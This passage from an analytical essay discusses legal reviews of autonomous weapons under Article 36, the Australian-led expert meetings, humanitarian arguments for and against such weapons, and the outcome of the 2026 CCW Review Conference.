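Jevglevskaja writes that many parties fail to conduct reviews "for various reasons", and that setting up a review system is hard even for simple weapons. Several departments have to cooperate, and someone has to find the right experts, take account of internal policies, obtain approvals and write everything up. Armed forces also rotate their staff, so a navy lawyer may spend two years learning how to question engineers about torpedoes and then move to a post in military justice, and the successor has to start again.

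These obstacles explain why reviews are slow or uneven better than they explain why a state has none. A defence ministry that can manage a large purchase can usually spare a lawyer to review it. The lack of any penalty probably matters as much. A state that skips a review saves time and money, and other governments are unlikely to find out.

Jevglevskaja also cites India as sceptical about Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil as sceptical about their usefulness for autonomous weapons. At a UN meeting of experts in 2016, some delegations said that national reviews had limited value without common international standards. Their concern is reasonable, since every state judges its own weapons by its own interpretation of the law. It is a reason not to rely on reviews alone, but it does not excuse parties to the Protocol, including China and Brazil, from conducting the reviews that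 Article 36 requires.

### What she would have states do

Above all, she recommends that parties without a review mechanism stop postponing one. AI will make reviews harder, and a state that starts late may not catch up with the technology. She also argues that any state able to develop or buy autonomous weapons should have the means to review them.

The last claim is convincing for a state that develops its own weapons, but less so for a small one that imports them. A country that can afford twenty armed drones may still lack engineers who can test the software. Its best chance to get the necessary evidence is before it signs the contract, when it can still make test data a condition of the purchase. The government needs someone by then who knows what to ask for, which is a good practical argument for her urgency.

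Jevglevskaja does not prescribe a design for the review mechanism. A small state could begin with a short ministerial order that names a reviewer, requires procurement officers to report planned purchases and prohibits fielding a weapon without a signed legal opinion. Denmark's regulation could serve as a model. Reviewing mortars and rifles first would give the staff some practice before they review a learning system, and written records would preserve some of their knowledge after they left.

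Her other recommendations, to restrict weapons whose compliance is in doubt and to adapt existing procedures to learning systems, concern the content of reviews. She treats technical expertise mainly as something reviewers need and may lack, and does not explain how a state should obtain it. The review mechanism also has to pass restrictions on to commanders, their lawyers and whoever trains the operators, because a ban on use near fishing grounds, for example, will protect nobody if it stays in a procurement file.

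### The expert meetings

Australia has tried to spread good practice by bringing reviewers together. The Australian Defence Force held expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024, and the Australian government convened a third in Geneva in March 2025. According to the University of Queensland's publication list, *Research Papers*, Jevglevskaja co-wrote the reports on both Sydney meetings. The reports summarise discussions among many participants rather than state her own views.

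In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the preparation for the first meeting. The project began with a study of every written submission states made in the UN talks from 2013 to 2023, and some by other participants such as the ICRC. Positions on legal reviews had barely developed in that time. The study grouped the material under six themes, among them the standards for reviews, the independence of reviewers, transparency, and the modifications that call for a new review. It produced 18 points for discussion. In Sydney, officials, academics and industry experts refined these and expanded them into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice". Sanders and Cavdarski call the list "nascent" and hope it will carry more weight as more participants help to draft it.

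The 2023 participants also identified problems that autonomy creates for existing review methods. They discussed how to define the scope of a review, how much context the reviewer needs, and where the review ends and advice to commanders begins. Jevglevskaja raised much the same problems in her Lieber Institute post in January 2024.

*Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second meeting, records a shift in focus towards how reviews fit into the rest of a defence organisation. Damian Copeland chaired the discussions, which covered the role of manufacturers, the security of autonomous systems, cooperation between lawyers and other specialists, and shared definitions. Government experts spent the first day describing their national practices to one another. In August 2024, Australia submitted a working paper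 on the meetings to the Group of Governmental Experts. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists the paper among the Group's documents.

*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes the Geneva meeting, which followed a similar pattern. Officials presented their national practices, and participants then considered how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting reviews. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, where Jevglevskaja is now a director, helped to organise the meeting. The record for the 2025 report lists the institute and UNSW Sydney among its contributors' affiliations, but this does not establish that she wrote any of it.

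#### Can voluntary sharing work?

The meetings aim to help states conduct better reviews and to build confidence between them. Voluntary sharing suits the first aim fairly well. A Norwegian reviewer can use an Australian test method without seeing the results for any Australian weapon, and her own engineers can find out if the method is poor. Liivoja thinks the UN debates and the interest they created may have encouraged Estonia, Finland and France to formalise or improve their procedures, though he warns that causation is hard to separate from correlation.

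So far, though, the meetings have mostly reached the states that need them least. Experts from eight countries attended in 2024: Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Singapore were already on Jevglevskaja's list of twenty. The report refers to a community of "like-minded States", and none of the governments she names as sceptical took part.

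Building confidence between rivals is harder, because each has to trust what the other says. Few states publish reviews, and the Protocol has no inspectors like those who check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government can describe an excellent procedure in Geneva and then ignore it at home, or approve every weapon its military wants. Full disclosure is unrealistic because it would reveal a weapon's limits to enemies. For example, if a navy revealed that its autonomous weapon may not attack where there are fishing boats, an enemy would know to hide its warships there.

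States could still disclose more without revealing anything useful to an enemy. They could publish their review procedures, as Denmark has done, and report each year how many weapons their reviewers approved, restricted or rejected. Outsiders could not fully check those figures, but a ministry that reported hundreds of approvals and no restrictions would face questions from its parliament.

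## Humanitarian arguments for and against autonomous weapons

A weapons review determines only whether a state may lawfully have a weapon. In a book chapter, *The Better Instincts of Humanity* (2021), and a short article based on it, *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja took up the wider question of whether the world would be better off without autonomous weapons. They complain that governments have discussed the risks of these weapons at length but have hardly discussed the possible benefits. The chapter appeared in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a collection meant to correct what its publisher calls a "heavily one-sided" public view of killer robots.

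### The case for weighing benefits

Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons appeal to humanity. Liivoja noticed the same pattern with other weapons in an earlier talk, *Humanitarian Arguments in Debates about International Arms Control*. Campaigners call a weapon cruel or indiscriminate, and opponents of a ban reply that the alternatives would hurt more people. Urueña offers a possible explanation in *Deciding what is humane*. He calls humanity, as a legal standard, an "empty vessel" that lets people with radically different opinions agree on a text. If he is right, appeals to humanity can't settle the debate, and the two sides have to compare what weapons actually do.

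Jevglevskaja and Liivoja note that the reports of the Group of Governmental Experts list the risks of unlawful harm to civilians and combatants, a lower threshold for using force, and hacking. On benefits, the 2019 report says only that states should consider how the technology might help in "upholding compliance" with international law. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja add greater accuracy in some contexts and autonomous self-destruction, both of which could reduce indiscriminate effects. Some governments had described humanitarian uses of autonomy in the talks, but Jevglevskaja and Liivoja think many participants avoid the subject because they fear it will legitimise the weapons and hinder a ban.

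They conclude that reasonable regulation has to balance risks against benefits, and that the benefits might sometimes be large enough to make using an autonomous weapon legally or ethically obligatory. The article doesn't explain where a legal obligation would come from, but the most likely source is the duty to take precautions in attack. Suppose a commander has to destroy a rocket launcher beside a clinic, and has unguided artillery and an autonomous munition that has passed review. If the autonomous munition would spare the clinic and the artillery would not, the commander must use the munition where feasible. This duty covers only weapons the force already has, so it doesn't oblige a state to buy any. It also doesn't require the commander to use the autonomous munition if a missile aimed by a person would spare the clinic equally well.

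The imbalance in the Group's reports is weaker evidence than the authors suggest. States set up the Group to consider whether these weapons need new limits, so it was always likely to focus on risks, and armed forces and manufacturers can promote the benefits elsewhere. Some supporters of regulation have also weighed the benefits against the risks, as the authors ask. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) accepts that autonomy has military value that states will find hard to give up, but concludes that the strategic and ethical risks are greater.

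Zając (2024) argues that the burden of proof in this debate should fall on different sides for different issues. One sensible way to apply this is to expect evidence from anyone who makes a prediction, whether they predict that autonomous weapons will save civilians or that they will make wars more frequent.

### Chemical weapons, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, who don't defend gas themselves, use chemical weapons to show that the dispute is old. Defenders of gas pointed out that it killed or permanently injured a relatively small share of its casualties, a ratio that one of them called an "index of its humaneness". After the First World War, Amos Fries of the US Chemical Warfare Service took part in a publicity campaign that presented gas as at least as humane as other weapons, according to History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?*. In *Callinicus*,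 a 1925 defence of chemical warfare, the British biologist Haldane called tear gas "the most humane weapon ever invented".

The ratio is misleading, though. A weapon that injures very many people can have a low death rate per casualty and still add to the total suffering. The figures also came largely from soldiers, who soon had gas masks. Civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja had no such protection in 1988, when Iraqi forces killed thousands of them with chemical weapons. Even tear gas looks less humane when combined with other weapons. American troops in Vietnam used it to drive people out of bunkers and tunnels, sometimes into gunfire. History News Network suggests measuring a weapon's inhumanity by its destructive power and its potential to harm noncombatants, a test that would have shown the weakness of Fries's case.

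But Haldane also made a point that supports the authors. He complained that an early treaty barred states from firing projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas, which ruled out tear-gas shells, but let armies release gas from cylinders on the ground. A rule drafted without comparing the alternatives can lead armies to use the more harmful one. The history of gas is therefore a reason to examine claims of benefit closely, especially those from an organisation whose future depends on the weapon, but not to refuse to hear them.

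The example of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area, supports the authors' argument better. In 2006 the United States argued that banning them would lead to "more suffering and less discrimination", presumably because armies would fire more ordinary shells. Campaigners replied that unexploded bomblets go on killing civilians for years. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The negotiators therefore did weigh benefits, and they made a limited form of autonomy one of the conditions for permitting a weapon.

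The same weapons show why such benefits need checking in the field. Israel's M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism and failed about 1% of the time in tests. But after the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid estimated that about 10% had failed to explode.

Supporters of early regulation prefer the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before armies had used them widely. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja reply that early battlefield evidence from laser devices had allowed reliable predictions of the harm. The distinction is fair, because a laser damages the retina in much the same way in any war, while the harm from an autonomous weapon depends on its software, its targets and where troops use it. Still, the laser ban shows that states can act on a good prediction before there are many victims, so the remaining question is how good the predictions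 about autonomous weapons are.

### Whether the harm is still hypothetical

In 2021 the authors thought these predictions were poor, partly because nobody had settled what they were about. Arms-control treaties usually deal with a specific type of weapon, but the Group was considering functions that any weapon might have. China had described a system that could learn autonomously and exceed human expectations, while other states saw autonomy as a matter of degree. The authors note in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, that on this second view autonomous weapons include Iron Dome, the AMRAAM air-to-air missile and the Harop, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target.

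If autonomous weapons are machines that don't exist yet, their harms and benefits are both hypothetical. In co-written work, Jevglevskaja accepts that the benefits are uncertain too, but thinks the limited autonomy in existing systems allows some projections. Anyone who cites Iron Dome as evidence that autonomy can protect civilians should also accept the American Patriot air-defence system as evidence of what can go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an incoming missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew in total.

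Neither of the two benefits cited requires a weapon to choose its own targets. A timer can make a mine destroy itself, and a satellite-guided bomb can fly accurately to coordinates that a person selected. Autonomous target selection helps most when a person would be too slow or when the enemy has jammed the communications link. Iron Dome is an example of the first case, since incoming rockets leave very little time to react. But its targets follow fairly predictable paths and have nobody on board, so its success is weak evidence that another system could distinguish fighters from civilians, and even weaker evidence that a learning system could.

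Events since 2021 have made it harder to call autonomous weapons hypothetical. That year, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used loitering munitions programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not confirm that they had killed anyone in that mode. Bode and colleagues (2023) noted reports that armed forces were using more and more systems that could qualify as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) calls them "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious. It says activists claim that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, and adds that widespread rollout hasn't happened.

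There is still little evidence of how many civilians this autonomy has killed or spared. Investigators who find drone fragments in a ruined house can often identify the model, but the fragments may not show whether software or a pilot chose the target. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's point about uncertainty therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The weapons exist, but nobody can yet say with much confidence whether they do more or less harm than the weapons they replace.

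### Flawed soldiers and idealised machines

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a bolder case for autonomous weapons in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and has sound judgment. Psychological research indicates that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion impair people's decisions, especially in combat. Because machines don't panic or take revenge, Heller thinks autonomous weapons may eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do.

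This supports Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, because it gives a reason to expect benefits beyond accuracy and self-destruction. It also corrects a common mistake in the debate, which is to judge a machine by its errors without considering how many a soldier would make in its place.

Critics can use Heller's method against him, because he may be comparing a realistic soldier with an idealised machine. Real systems are trained on biased data, bought in a rush and used by commanders under pressure to strike more targets. Some human failings also remain, since people write the software, define the targets and decide where to launch. An angry soldier may fire at one family, but a bad target profile can repeat the same mistake in every unit that carries the software. The ICRC argues that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, yet today's most technologically sophisticated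 conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is good evidence that precise weapons don't guarantee restraint, but not that less precise weapons would have killed fewer people in the same wars.

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, dispute that an absence of emotion is an advantage. They open with a letter from the philosopher Günther Anders to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology was turning people into parts of a machine, who could do terrible things without knowing it. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons continue a history of systematic killing, in which those who kill lose their sense of moral responsibility and come to see their victims as worth less. On this view, some of the feelings that Heller treats as defects also make soldiers hesitate.

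#### The objection from human dignity

Most legal criticism of autonomous weapons concerns the risk that a machine will mistake civilians for targets. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* warns campaigners not to rely on this criticism. Better technology may let the weapons distinguish civilians from combatants well enough that it no longer applies. The criticism also implies that autonomous attacks on combatants are acceptable as long as civilians are safe. The alternative is an objection based on human dignity, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It holds that a machine violates a person's dignity when it selects and kills them, because it processes them as data and cannot understand what it means to take a life.

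Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, examines arguments for and against prohibiting autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. One difficulty with the dignity objection is that artillery shells and landmines don't recognise anyone's humanity either. Its defenders can answer that a gunner at least decides to fire at someone, but this doesn't work well for a mine laid years earlier. Dignity is also open to Urueña's criticism of humanity as a legal standard, since he considers both concepts empty by design.

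If an autonomous weapon would kill five bystanders where a human crew would kill twenty, someone who holds that dignity forbids the weapon in all cases has to accept fifteen more deaths. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's balancing approach avoids that result, but it has no obvious way to include dignity. People who object on grounds of dignity regard it as a limit on what armies may do, not as a harm to weigh against others, so better data on civilian casualties won't resolve the disagreement.

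### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban only some autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that pose an unacceptable risk of violating the law of armed conflict, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. It would allow others but restrict their types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

The ICRC's proposal answers much of Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's argument. States could keep a system such as Iron Dome under the second tier, along with most of the benefits the two scholars mention. States also wouldn't have to agree on every system that counts as autonomous before prohibiting a few kinds. The two sides still disagree about weapons that target people. The ICRC would prohibit even an accurate one, while Jevglevskaja and Liivoja would require states to consider first whether it might save lives.

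### The 2026 Review Conference

In 2021, Jevglevskaja thought states were unlikely to agree soon on rules specific to autonomous weapons. The result of the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026, supports her forecast. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, showed broad support for a treaty. But the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

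Løvold, who writes for a group that advocates a treaty, describes how states weakened the text. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. After Russia and the United States objected, "protocol" became "instrument". Early on Saturday 21 November, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed, both reportedly because Russia objected. States finally agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling its legal status. ABC News reports that the work is due by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal this year.

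Jevglevskaja's forecast has proved more accurate than the explanation she and Liivoja gave for the deadlock. They expected a one-sided discussion of risks, and confusion about what an autonomous weapon is, to hinder agreement. By September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had adopted a description of these weapons, but two months later the conference still failed to open negotiations. A fuller account of the benefits might have made a treaty more attractive to the United States, but it would probably not have persuaded Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

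Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. Willing governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing treaties without waiting for the major military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come much sooner than a consensus text, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States have joined neither of the earlier treaties.
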